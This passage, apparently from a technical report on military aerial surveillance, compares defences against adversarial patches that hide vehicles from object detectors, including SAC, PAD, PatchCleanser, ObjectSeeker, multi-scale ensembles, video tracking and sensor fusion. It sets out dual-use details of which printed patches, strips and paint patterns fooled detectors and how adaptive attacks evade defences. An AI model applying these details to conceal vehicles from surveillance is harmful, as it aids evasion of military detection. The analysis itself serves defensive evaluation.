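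The segmenter's mask may have holes or ragged edges, so SAC completes its shape. Suppose the patch is a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and the mask differs from it in at most 20 pixels. SAC blacks out every 10 by 10 square that differs from the mask by 20 pixels or fewer. The patch is one of those squares, so SAC covers all of it. If the patch size is unknown, SAC repeats the search for several sizes. This guarantee holds only if the segmenter's mask was nearly right.

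Liu and colleagues tested SAC on xView, a public collection of overhead imagery. The table gives the mAP with a 75-by-75-pixel patch in each image. In the adaptive attack, they computed the patch against the defence and the detector together.

| Defence | Clean | Older attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 23.3 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| Adversarial training | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
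| SAC | 27.2 | 23.6 | 23.0 |

SAC lost almost no accuracy to the adaptive attack, the strongest its developers could find. Most of that resistance comes from the later stages of the method. When the segmenter was trained only on ready-made patches, it kept mAP at 13.6. Training it on patches computed against it raised mAP to 17.6, and shape completion provided the rest of the improvement.

An attacker can also make the patch fainter, so that its texture stands out less. Liu and colleagues found that SAC protects less well as patches fade, though still better than no defence. But fading also weakens the patch. In the linear model described earlier, a patch of 200 pixels lowered the total by 5, enough to cancel a score of 3. At half the contrast it lowers the total by only 2.5, and the model still reports a vehicle. To succeed at that contrast, the attacker would need a larger patch, of more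 than 240 pixels.

The test was easier for SAC because the patches appeared at random positions. Many of them probably lay beside the objects, so masking them removed nothing the detector needed. When a patch is on a vehicle's roof, the mask hides the roof too.

SAC's test on printed patches used only 138 photographs, all of patches designed as decoys. With SAC, the number of successful attacks fell from 11 (7.97 per cent) to 3 (2.17 per cent). These were transfer attacks, which may explain why so few worked even without a defence.

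### Entropy, mutual information and compression

A trained segmenter is itself a neural network that an attacker can try to deceive. Jedi, a method by Tarchoun and colleagues, starts instead from a statistic called entropy, which measures how varied the pixels in a small window are:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels in the window that have brightness i. A window of uniform grey has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with 16 equally common levels has 4 bits. Computed patches tend to be busy, so they show up as areas of high entropy. *SpaNN* (2025), a paper on detecting several patches at once, lists the steps of a detector based on Jedi:

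1. Compute the entropy around every pixel.
2. Keep the areas above a threshold, which depends on the entropy of clean images.
3. Tidy up their outlines with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it.
4. Paint over the marked areas and run the model again.
5. Report an attack if the model's output has changed.

The threshold is a weak point because foliage, rubble and crowded car parks are also visually busy. If the defender sets it high enough to ignore them, a moderately busy patch also goes undetected.

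PAD looks at how a region relates to its surroundings. One of its two cues is mutual information, the amount that one region A reveals about another region B:

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

H(A, B) is the joint entropy of the two regions. Neighbouring pieces of road or roof share a lot of information because they resemble each other, while a patch shares little with the metal around it. The other cue is that a pasted-in patch tends to change by a different amount from the rest of the photograph when software compresses the image again. This cue is probably weaker against a printed patch, which passes through the same camera and compression as everything else in the scene. PAD can also use a general segmentation network to sharpen the patch's outline.

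The obvious way to weaken all these cues is to make the patch smoother. Attackers already have a reason to do so, since a distant camera loses the fine detail in a printed patch. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, added a penalty for abrupt colour changes when they computed patches against an overhead car detector. With a moderate penalty, the patches looked less unnatural and remained competitive as attacks. A patch smooth enough to pass for bare paint would presumably lose most of its effect, but it is unclear how effective a patch would be if it were only just smooth enough to evade Jedi or PAD.

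### When the software finds the patch but misses the car

Wang and colleagues used PAD as the patch-removal method in their 2026 comparison. They regard it as the leading one and cite earlier tests in which it did better than SAC, Jedi and ObjectSeeker, a masking method described below. On their street camera, however, PAD and the other defences they compared with ARMOR did little to restore detection of the hidden cars. They report, without giving figures, that Jedi and SAC performed about as well as PAD.

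In one example from Wang and colleagues, PAD masked only one of two patches. They suggest that the patterns looked more normal because the patches were smooth and a construction site was in view. The detector also missed the car whose patch PAD had masked, so locating a patch does not ensure that the detector finds the object.

The hidden roof cannot be the whole explanation, because patches of random pixels cover the same area and most of the detectors still gave those cars a confidence of about 0.78 to 0.90. The mask may have left part of the pattern visible, or the masked area itself may have confused a detector that had not been trained on masked images. To address the second problem, Liu and colleagues suggest training the detector on images with random black blocks, an approach similar to ARMOR's training with random patches. A single picture is not enough to determine the cause, but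 it shows why a test should count the objects detected rather than the patches found.

Even these results may flatter PAD, because Wang and colleagues left it out when they computed the adaptive pattern.

### Masking with a proof

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoided the search for a cue altogether. Their method works with any image classifier and comes with a certificate that covers even an attacker who knows everything about the defence. The defender has to assume a maximum patch size. The software then works as follows:

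1. Choose a set of masks such that every patch of the assumed size lies completely inside at least one of them.
2. Cover the image with each mask in turn and record the classifier's label. If all the labels agree, output that label.
3. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label, leave it in place, and add every mask in the set as a second one.
4. If all the two-mask labels agree with that minority label, output it. Otherwise discard it and try the next.
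5. If no minority label passes, output the majority label from step 2.

Step 3 assumes that once a mask has removed the patch, covering a little more of the image should not change the label. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will cover it and the label will change.

The proof depends on a check engineers make in advance on a clean image with a known label. They run the classifier on the image with every pair of masks applied, including each mask paired with itself. If it gives the correct label every time, no patch of the assumed size can change the final output for that image.

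Suppose a strip of ten pixels shows a truck and the defender assumes a patch two pixels wide. Mask A covers pixels 1 to 4, mask B covers 4 to 7 and mask C covers 7 to 10. The masks start three pixels apart and overlap by one, so any two neighbouring pixels fit inside one of them. In general, masks that start s pixels apart must be p + s − 1 pixels wide to cover every patch of width p, or 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 pixels here.

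The clean strip passes the check, so the classifier outputs "truck" for every pair of masks. The attacker puts a patch on pixels 5 and 6, which only mask B covers. Whenever mask B is in place, the classifier receives the same input as in the check, so it outputs "truck". In all other cases, the worst case is that the attacker can choose the label.

| First mask | Alone | With A added | With B added | With C added |
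|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | attacker's choice | attacker's choice | truck | attacker's choice |
| B | truck | truck | truck | truck |
| C | attacker's choice | attacker's choice | truck | attacker's choice |

The software could output a wrong label in only three ways, and the table rules out each of them:

- All the one-mask labels agree on a wrong label. They cannot, because mask B gives "truck".
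- A wrong minority label passes the second round. It cannot, because adding mask B always gives "truck" and breaks the agreement.
- No minority label passes, and the majority label is wrong. But then "truck" is itself a minority label, and the row for mask B shows that it passes.

The same argument holds wherever the attacker puts the patch, but only if the patch is no larger than the defender assumed. For example, a patch on pixels 3 to 5 does not fit inside any of the three masks, so no row of the table is guaranteed to be all "truck".

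### How much PatchCleanser protects, and at what price

Engineers can run the check only on labelled images, so the usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images that pass. On ImageNet, with masks sized for a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, PatchCleanser's best version had a certified accuracy of 62.1 per cent, compared with 26.0 per cent for the best earlier method. Its accuracy on clean images was 83.9 per cent, less than one percentage point below that of the same classifier without the defence.

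These figures mean that at most 26 per cent of the images that PatchCleanser labels correctly when clean are vulnerable to attack, so an attacker who would otherwise always succeed needs, on average, at least 3.8 times as many attempts per success. The factor of 4.7 estimated earlier for adversarial training is higher, but a better attack could reduce it, whereas no attack with a single 2 per cent patch can reduce PatchCleanser's factor below 3.8 on those test images.

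The certificate weakens as the attack grows, even when the defender adjusts the masks to match:

| Patches the defender allows for | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4 |
| One square, 3% | 59.0 |
| One square, about 8% | 46.1 |
| One square, 25% | 20.5 |
| Any single rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8 |
| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8 |

The last two figures come from a sample of 500 images. On that sample, certified accuracy was 63.2 per cent against one square of 2 per cent. Splitting the same area into two squares lowers it by more than 17 points and requires no extra material. Failing the check does not mean that an attack exists, so the attacker still has to find a pair of patches that works. Overestimating the patch size does less harm than underestimating it. When the defender allowed for four times the real area, clean accuracy hardly changed and certified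 accuracy fell gradually.

PatchCleanser requires a lot of computing time. With 36 masks, it took about 672 milliseconds per image. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3 per cent. A clean image usually needs little more than the first 36 runs of the classifier. If the labels disagree widely, the total can approach 1,300 runs, so an attacker who fails to change the output may still slow the system down. Allowing for two patches takes much more computing, since there are 666 ways to place up to two of the 36 masks. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some frames of a video or sharing the work among several processors. *PatchCURE* (2023) is an attempt to reduce the computing, in part by applying the masks to the network's intermediate features.

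A defender with analysts available could accept a weaker guarantee. An older method, Minority Reports, also covers parts of the image in turn, but does no more than raise an alarm when it detects a possible patch. With the same masks, it reached a certified rate of 74.3 per cent. An alarm is enough to defeat a hiding attack if someone then looks at the image. But an attacker can set off false alarms by putting patches on worthless objects, as with decoys.

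*PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for classifiers that give one label per image, and extends it to classifiers that can give several. Surveillance, however, usually requires a detector, which also locates each object in the image.

### From one label to many boxes

For object detectors, *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) replaces the small masks with large ones. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it masks one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps sides, for 120 runs in total. If a line does not cross the patch, one of its two runs excludes the patch entirely. The defender therefore does not need to guess the patch's size or shape.

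Many of the runs find the same object, or a piece of it, so the software must remove duplicates. It also runs the detector on the full image and discards a box from a half-image if more than 60 per cent of that box lies inside a full-image box of the same class. An attacker might try to exploit this with a misplaced box that displaces a good one, but the 60 per cent rule limits the damage. If the good box lies within the object and covers half of it, any box that displaces it must contain more than 60 per cent of the good box, and so more than 30 per cent of the object.

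The certificate guarantees that, for a given object in a labelled image, no patch within stated limits can stop the system from reporting a correctly labelled box that covers at least part of the object. In the main tests, any overlap counted. The table shows the share of objects certified in two collections of everyday photographs, VOC and COCO, against one patch covering 1 per cent of the image. The developers set the detector to find 80 per cent of the objects in VOC and 60 per cent in COCO without an attack.

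| Where the attacker may put the patch | VOC (%) | COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| Close to the object | 46.7 | 28.8 |
| On the object | 18.0 | 15.5 |

On clean images, average precision fell by only about one point. But an attacker who wants to hide a vehicle will normally put the pattern on the vehicle itself, where the certificate is weakest. On VOC, up to about 78 per cent of the objects that the detector normally finds could then be open to attack, so the certificate guarantees only a 1.3-fold rise in the cost per success. Actual protection may be better, since the certificate allows for any pixel values, including colours that no printer can reproduce. Protection may be worse for aerial images, where a vehicle can be smaller than 1 per cent of the frame.

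When Xiang and colleagues increased the patch from 1 to 10 per cent of the image, the certified share stayed almost the same for patches far from the object or close to it, and fell only for patches on it. Defending against several patches is harder. If one strip lies to the left of a parked car and another to the right, no single half-image mask can hide both without also hiding most of the car, so the software has to combine masks. With two patches of 0.5 per cent each, the certified share was 51.7 per cent for distant patches, 24.6 per cent for close ones and 5.1 per cent for patches on the object. These figures are estimates, because the researchers could check only a sample of the possible positions.

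ObjectSeeker also needs far more computing than an ordinary detector. Eight graphics processors and other speedups cut the delay to 40 milliseconds per image, but that much hardware could run only in a ground station, not on a small drone. The certificate covers only hiding attacks. Because the software reports a confident detection from any single half-image, an attacker trying to create a decoy has more chances to succeed.

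### What a certificate is worth to an army

A certificate does not depend on secrecy, so its guarantee still holds if the enemy captures a drone and copies the model, the masks and the code, whereas a secret scrambling key would be exposed. But certified accuracy is measured on labelled test images. It is weak evidence of performance in a new region with different vehicles and terrain, and an analyst cannot use it to tell whether today's picture is protected.

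The larger problem is that the enemy can use a bigger patch than the defense assumes. Paint can cover a whole vehicle, and a mask that hides all the paint also hides the vehicle. The guarantees of PatchCleanser and ObjectSeeker do not cover this case. Forcing the enemy to use a larger pattern helps the defender only if that pattern is substantially more expensive or easier to notice.

The roof patch that Woo and Lee printed measured 1,189 by 841 millimetres, or one square metre. The strips they laid around a car were each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so two cover about 1.3 square metres and three about 1.9. Strips therefore need little more material than a roof patch, but they work only while the vehicle is parked. A truck 7 metres long, 2.5 wide and 3 high has about 75 square metres of roof and sides. If covering all of it added a hypothetical 3,000 dollars to each use, the cost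 per success in the earlier painted-pattern example would rise from 875 to 4,625 dollars. The attacker would then use the tarpaulin from that example, which cost 2,000.

The extra expense could also be much smaller, because armies paint their vehicles anyway and a painted pattern lasts for many missions. The attacker would then pay mainly to compute a pattern that works from every side and to apply it accurately. A fully painted truck may not attract more attention than one with a square metre of printed colour on a plain roof, which looks odd, because an irregular pattern over the whole vehicle resembles ordinary camouflage.

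ObjectSeeker's certificate is more useful against an attacker who hopes to hide several vehicles with one pattern. Enlarging a distant patch helps the attacker so little that a single panel on the ground is unlikely to conceal a whole convoy. The attacker has to treat each vehicle separately, buying more material and risking exposure each time.

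## Combining image scales and video frames from one sensor

A single camera can give the defender several chances to find a vehicle, because software can resize each picture before the detector processes it and a video camera takes many pictures a second. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining detections across image scales because they expect a pattern that fools the detector at one size to fail at others. They also expect video to expose these failures. They base this largely on a drone test in the Californian desert.

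### The Jeep test

The team filmed a Jeep Wrangler from a drone at up to 400 feet (122 metres), with printed patches on the vehicle or on the ground beside its route. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same test more fully. The team recorded 22 video sequences, mostly at 400 feet. The patches targeted three versions of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, each adapted to a different collection of overhead images. The attacker had the exact models and their training images, but no pictures of the desert site.

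For each model they computed two patches, 160 and 320 pixels wide, and first inserted them digitally into test images. The table gives the mAP.

| Detector adapted to | Clean | Random pattern, 320 pixels | Computed patch, 160 pixels | Computed patch, 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (xView) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Aerial photographs of cars | 45 | 27 | 19 | 0 |
| Drone photographs of a Humvee | 71 | 71 | 14 | 2 |

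The larger patches cut every score to nearly zero, although the satellite model was poor to begin with. The winner of the xView competition scored 28.

A detector can have a low mAP and still find the vehicles. Hartnett and colleagues also measured recall, the share of real objects for which the detector draws a roughly correct box, counting up to 100 boxes per picture however low their confidence. On the Humvee pictures, recall fell only from 77 to 73 per cent. The detector still drew boxes around most of the Humvees, but the patch also caused many false ones. On the photographs of cars, recall fell from 62 to 1 per cent.

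The attack, which Lee and Kolter published in 2019, changes the patch's pattern to raise the detector's total loss. Here it mostly filled the patch with false detections, which makes the patch closer to a decoy than to camouflage. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that someone trying to hide a Jeep would not put such a patch on its roof. They put it there so they could film it against many backgrounds.

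The two accounts differ on whether the printed patches worked. Zhang and colleagues report that the patches confused the detectors up to a height of about 100 feet, for example by making them report one Jeep as two objects. Above that, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which the patches worked as intended. They probably applied a stricter standard, since they expected the detectors to report many false objects inside the patch and miss real ones around it. Neither group reports that the patches hid the Jeep below 100 feet.

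Hartnett and colleagues then looked for the cause. The patches still worked when they inserted them digitally into the desert footage, so the scenery was not the cause. Close-up phone photos of the printed patches also produced false detections, but a phone photo of the Jeep with several patches attached did not. They suspected the change of scale. In a digital test, shrinking either the patch or the surrounding image to 89.5 per cent of its size was enough to stop the attack from working.

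The printed patches had changed size by far more than that. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 0.3 metres, so a 160-pixel patch represents a square 48 metres wide, while the largest print was 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide. If the drone had a typical wide-angle lens, its picture from 400 feet covered about 180 metres of ground from side to side, and the largest print spanned about 13 pixels.

Attackers can prepare for changes of scale by resizing the patch at random while they compute it. Hartnett and colleagues did this for one patch, using sizes from half to double the original, and saw no improvement. But the smallest size they used was 80 pixels, half of the original 160, and on the same assumption about the lens the print would have spanned only about 50 pixels even at 100 feet. The test is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who prepares for the right range of sizes.

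### Printed patches that worked from 60 metres

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested a better-prepared attacker. They had the exact detector, a version of the widely used YOLOv3 that they had adapted to aerial photographs of cars, and hundreds of pictures of each site taken from the height at which they would later film. Their attack was a true hiding attack because it lowered the detector's confidence that an object was present. They varied the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast while computing the attack.

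They filmed three cars in a side street from the tenth floor of a building (40 metres up) and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The roof patches were 1.19 metres long and 0.84 metres wide. The table gives the detector's average confidence in a patched car as a share of its confidence in the same car without a patch.

| Site and patch | Share of confidence left (%) |
|---|---|
| Side street, roof patch, parked cars | 20 to 29 |
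| Side street, roof patch, moving cars | 29 and 34 |
| Side street, strips on the ground around the car | 43 and 75 |
| Car park, roof patch, blue car | 21 |
| Car park, roof patch, grey car | 51 |
| Car park, roof patch, white car | 75 |

Sixty metres is about 200 feet, twice the height at which the RAND team's patches stopped having any effect. However, the results varied by car. Without patches, cars in the car park typically scored above 0.9. If the white car did too, its confidence with patches still averaged about 0.67, enough for a system with the usual threshold of 0.50 to report it. The grey car would have been near the threshold, and the system would usually have missed the blue one.

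Woo and Lee studied the same kind of attack in 2026, but their paper adds only digital evidence. Their table of physical results cites Du and colleagues and gives identical scores and frame totals, so the two papers contain only one field experiment.

In the new digital tests, the detector had an mAP of 56.2 on clean pictures of the side street.

| Placement | mAP with a random pattern | mAP with a computed pattern | Fall in confidence with a computed pattern (%) |
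|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0 | 6.0 | 73 |
| Three strips around the car | 27.3 | 7.5 | 86 |
| Two strips beside the car | 39.7 | 10.9 | 67 |

A random pattern on the roof lowered mAP by 36 points, compared with 50 for the computed pattern. An attacker could therefore get much of the effect without computing a pattern or knowing the model, although the random pattern lowered confidence by only 29 per cent.

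The strips lowered confidence most in the digital tests but did worse than the roof patches in the field. Woo and Lee suggest this is because ground strips depend on exact placement, while a roof patch moves with the car. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about patterns around the target in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, and claim strong physical results that carry over between aerial detectors.

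Woo and Lee also simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in lighting while computing some patches, and concluded that this did not help the attacker. Their confidence scores support this conclusion, but measured by mAP, the patches computed with simulated weather were slightly more damaging for all three placements, in both clear and bad weather.

### Does a distant camera require a patch the size of a football field?

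Zhang and colleagues argue that to fool distant sensors, an attacker would plausibly have to paint patches at least as large as football fields, which no vehicle could carry. Their example is an aircraft at 25,000 feet looking at a target 250 kilometres away.

What matters to the attacker is how many pixels the pattern covers, and that depends on the lens as well as the distance. The width of ground that one pixel covers is

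g = R × p / F

where R is the distance, p is the width of a pixel on the sensor and F is the focal length of the lens. If the camera is twice as far away but its lens is twice as long, g stays the same. Satellites far above any aircraft took the xView images, and each pixel still covers only 0.3 metres.

If each pixel covers a width of g on the ground, a patch must be n × g wide to span n pixels. Du and colleagues trained their detector on photographs with 0.15 metres per pixel and describe their own pictures as similar. If their software passed images of the cars to the detector at about that scale, the roof patch covered only 8 by 6 pixels.

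| Width of ground per pixel | Patch 8 pixels wide | Patch 160 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m | 1.2 m | 24 m |
| 0.3 m | 2.4 m | 48 m |
| 1 m | 8 m | 160 m |

An American football field is about 49 metres wide, so the claim holds for a 160-pixel patch in a satellite image. But the RAND team chose that size for its computation, and an attacker can choose a smaller one. An 8-pixel patch would be as wide as a football field only if each pixel covered about 6 metres. At that scale a whole car fits inside one pixel, so the defender could not identify it even without a patch.

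The same reasoning applies at any distance. To identify a truck, the defender needs enough pixels on it, and a pattern covering the truck fills most of those pixels. Distance removes fine detail, so the attacker needs a coarser pattern, but a coarse pattern can still lower the detector's confidence. When Woo and Lee smoothed their strips until they were almost a single colour, confidence fell by 47 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for the best setting and 21 per cent for random strips.

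In the 250-kilometre example, diffraction limits the smallest detail the camera can resolve to about 1.22 × wavelength × distance / lens width, or 56 centimetres for visible light and a lens 30 centimetres wide. A one-metre roof patch would be only about two such details across and would probably fail. The aircraft would also be less than two degrees above the horizontal, so its camera would see the roof almost edge-on. The side of a truck 7 metres long and 3 metres high, however, would be about 12 details long and 5 high. A pattern painted there, no larger than the truck, might work if haze left enough contrast.

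Zhang and colleagues also say that roof patches and camouflage paint are not feasible on a moving vehicle. The detector kept only 29 and 34 per cent of its confidence on the moving cars in the side street, which is evidence against this claim at short range. Neither team has field results for long range.

### Detectors at several scales

The RAND proposal works in three steps:

1. The software makes several copies of each picture, some larger and some smaller than the original.
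2. A separate detector, trained for vehicles of that size, processes each copy.
3. The software fuses the detections, and sends the picture to an analyst if the detectors disagree.

Zhang and colleagues think an attack is extremely unlikely to work at every scale, but they did not test the proposal. The digital patch that failed at 89.5 per cent of its size gives the proposal some support, although the attacker who made that patch had not allowed for changes in scale. An adaptive attacker would compute one pattern against all the detectors at once, as Athalye and colleagues did when they defeated random resizing.

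The benefit depends on whether the detectors fail together. Suppose that an attack hides a vehicle from each of four detectors 80 per cent of the time, and that the system reports whatever any of them finds. If the failures are independent, all four miss the vehicle 41 per cent of the time, and the attacker needs about twice as many attempts per success. If the detectors always fail together, the number of attempts does not change. The combined system can also raise more false alarms, in up to 4 per cent of pictures if each detector raises one in 1 per cent.

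The four detectors are probably not independent, because they all use resized copies of the same image. Shrinking the image removes detail from the vehicle as well as the patch, and enlarging it adds no information. If four detectors require too many resources, Zhang and colleagues suggest using a single detector that can identify vehicles at the smallest possible scale, so that the attacker needs an impractically large patch. But if a detector identifies a truck from only a few dozen pixels, paint on the truck can change most of them.

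### A multi-resolution defence and its re-evaluation

The closest published test of the idea concerns image classifiers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a single network that receives copies of an image at several resolutions, each with random noise added. The network produces class scores at many of its internal layers as well as the last one, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores.

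CrossMax is meant to stop a few corrupted layers from deciding the result. Suppose three layers score "car" above "road" by 4, 2 and 3 points, and an attack makes a fourth score "road" above "car" by 20. Averaging the scores gives "road". CrossMax first shifts each layer's scores so that its top class gets 0, then shifts each class's scores so that its highest score across the layers is 0. Finally, it takes the third-highest score for each class. "Car" gets 0 and "road" gets −3, so the output is "car".

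The developers claimed that, without adversarial training, the defence was 72 per cent accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), who were unconnected with the RAND study, tested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained the defence with its developers' public code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. Each of the last three rows adds to the attack in the row above it.

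| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Repeated gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradient averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

CrossMax and the random noise had masked the gradient. To get around CrossMax, the attackers replaced it with a plain average, computed the alteration on that version and used it against the real defence. AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 imply that the defence multiplies the attacker's cost per success by about 3.3, but the full attack reduces that factor to about 1.1.

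The first version of this re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but it contained an error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the limit of 8/255 to each round separately, so the total change to a pixel could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.

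Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20 per cent on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model, under an attack that kept to the limit. That is about half the 42.7 per cent of the best adversarially trained model. He argues that some successful attacks should not count because they changed what people saw. When he showed a lecture audience an altered picture of a house, they took it for a road, as the model had. But he showed only two such pictures and gave the audience a short list of answers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that some of their own alterations resembled the new class and others did not.

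These experiments show that processing one image at several resolutions does not necessarily make the resulting errors independent, and that a standard test can miss the problem. Because the experiments altered every pixel of tiny images, they do not establish how well separate detectors would perform against a painted truck.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Each video frame gives the defender a new picture rather than another copy of the same one. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a patch worked 99 per cent of the time, the detector would identify a moving vehicle in one frame in a hundred, or once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. They believe a clever algorithm could build an accurate track of the vehicle from those detections.

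In an endnote they state the assumption behind this figure, which is that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. If q is the share of frames in which the patch works, f the number of frames per second and b the number of frames for which each success or failure lasts, the chance that the vehicle stays hidden for T seconds is

q^(T × f / b)

With independent frames (b = 1), the chance of staying hidden for 10 seconds is 0.99^300, or 5 per cent. If each outcome lasts for 30 frames, 10 seconds contains only ten independent outcomes, and the chance rises to 0.99^10, or 90 per cent. The average gap between detections grows from 3.3 seconds to more than 90 seconds.

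The attacker's costs change just as sharply. In the earlier example of a painted pattern, each attempt cost 700 dollars. Hiding the vehicle for 10 seconds would cost about 14,300 dollars per success if frames are independent, but only 774 dollars if each outcome lasts a second. If outcomes last a second, hiding it for a full minute would cost about 1,280 dollars per success, still less than the 2,000 dollars for the tarpaulin.

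Errors are likely to persist from one frame to the next because the vehicle, patch, light and angle hardly change in a thirtieth of a second. The field results of Du and colleagues support this. If success varied at random from frame to frame, with the same odds for every car, the averages over a long video would be nearly equal. In the car park they ranged from 21 to 75 per cent of normal confidence, so much of the variation came from the car and its lighting. These averages do not show how long each failure lasted, which is required for the calculation. A defender could measure this by filming its own patched vehicles and counting the consecutive missed frames in each failure.

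### Why one detection is not enough

Suppose a detector raises a false alarm at some spot in one frame out of a thousand. An hour of video contains 108,000 frames, so a system that accepted every detection would raise 108 false alarms an hour. Tracking software therefore usually waits for several detections that fit one plausible path before it accepts a track. If it requires three within the same second, and false alarms are independent, the rate falls to about one every three days. The actual improvement is smaller, because a rock that looks like a truck in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

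The same rule makes a hidden vehicle harder to find. The table gives the chance that the system reports it within 10 seconds, treating each second separately.

| Frames in which the patch works (%) | One detection needed, independent frames | Three in a second needed, independent frames | Three in a second needed, outcomes last a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 95% | 3% | 10% |
| 95 | over 99.9% | 88% | 40% |
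| 90 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 65% |

When a patch works in 99 per cent of frames, requiring three detections removes almost all of the benefit that Zhang and colleagues expected from independent frames. Persistence from frame to frame then helps the defender slightly, because the detector can make all three detections in the rare second when the patch fails, but it helps the attacker when the patch is weaker.

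A looser rule could accept detections several seconds apart. But a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second covers 50 metres in 3.3 seconds. The software could still link the detections on an empty desert track, whereas on a busy road it might assign them to different vehicles.

### Using the sequence of frames

Woo and Lee suggest checking whether detections stay consistent over time, because a patch may cause unusual changes from frame to frame even when it hides the vehicle in most frames. They did not test the idea. In its simplest form, software tracks each vehicle, predicts where it should appear next, and alerts an analyst if the vehicle vanishes on open ground.

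The check works only if the system has already found the vehicle. If a driver attaches the patch under cover before the drone arrives, the software has no track to lose. Ordinary gaps in detection would also cause alerts. In the desert test, the Jeep raised clouds of dust and passed behind trees, and both interfered with detection even without a patch.

Another method is to add up weak evidence across frames instead of discarding it, which radar engineers call track-before-detect. If an attack lowers the detector's confidence in a car from 0.9 to 0.2, the car is below the reporting threshold in every frame, but it may still score higher than the empty road around it. The software adds the scores along each possible path, so a car that scores 0.2 for 30 frames reaches 6, while a patch of road that scores 0.02 reaches only 0.6. Persistent errors do less harm to this method because it doesn't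 need any frame in which the attack fails.

The side-street tests by Wang and colleagues make this plausible, because a detector with very low confidence in the patched cars still ranked nearly all of them above the rest of the picture. The method would work less well where rubble or parked machinery produces steady low scores, since those add up too. An attacker who knows about the method would have to push the vehicle's score down to the background's level instead of just below the threshold, which is harder but may be possible.

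Attackers have also begun to target tracking. Woo and Lee cite PapMOT, a 2024 attack by Long and colleagues that uses a printed patch to disrupt both the detection of an object and the software's ability to recognise it as the same object in later frames. A defender who relies on video therefore has to test the detector and tracker together, against a patch designed to disrupt both.

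## Fusing different kinds of sensor

A camera records the same paint on a vehicle in every frame, so a pattern that deceives the camera in one frame will often deceive it in the next. A radar responds to the vehicle's shape and material instead of its colours, and a radio receiver responds only to the vehicle's transmissions. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect a printed patch to have no effect on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) or signals intelligence. They think an attacker would find it much harder to deceive the camera, the radar and the receiver at once.

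They did not test this, and they cite an interview with a DARPA expert for the claim that several kinds of sensor could be an effective countermeasure. The main experimental evidence comes from self-driving vehicles, not military systems. These vehicles combine cameras with radar or LiDAR, a sensor that times laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points.

### Where the data come together

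Engineers can merge data from different sensors at three stages:

- Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data before a model searches them for objects. For example, software can attach a LiDAR distance to the matching camera pixel.
- Feature-level fusion first runs each sensor's data through its own network, which turns them into features, numbers that describe shapes, textures or distances. Further layers combine the features and produce one set of detections.
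- Decision-level fusion, or late fusion, runs a complete model on each sensor's data and then compares the finished detections.

Khan and colleagues note that early fusion lets a network learn from both sensors together but needs precise calibration and a lot of computing, while late fusion is more modular. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes one mixed design, in which the camera's detections determine which part of the LiDAR data the software searches.

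The RAND scenario uses decision-level fusion, which suits an army because its sensors rarely share a platform. A car's camera and LiDAR record the same street at almost the same moment, but a satellite's radar image and a drone's video may be 20 minutes apart. In that time a truck moving at 15 metres a second can travel 18 kilometres, so merging pixels or features from the two recordings makes little sense for moving vehicles. The software instead has to work out whether the separate detections from each sensor belong to the same truck.

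### How many sensors have to agree

The simplest decision-level rule reports a target when at least k of n sensors detect it. Suppose that all n sensors would detect a real target without an attack. To hide it, the attacker must leave no more than k − 1 detections, and so has to suppress n − k + 1 sensors. To fake a target, the attacker must cause k false detections. The two numbers always have the same sum:

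(n − k + 1) + k = n + 1

If the system reports a target only when at least k sensors detect it, raising k by one means an attacker must fool one more sensor to fake a target but one fewer to hide a real one. Adding a sensor raises the sum of the number needed to fake and the number needed to hide by only one, so it makes either hiding or faking harder, but not both.

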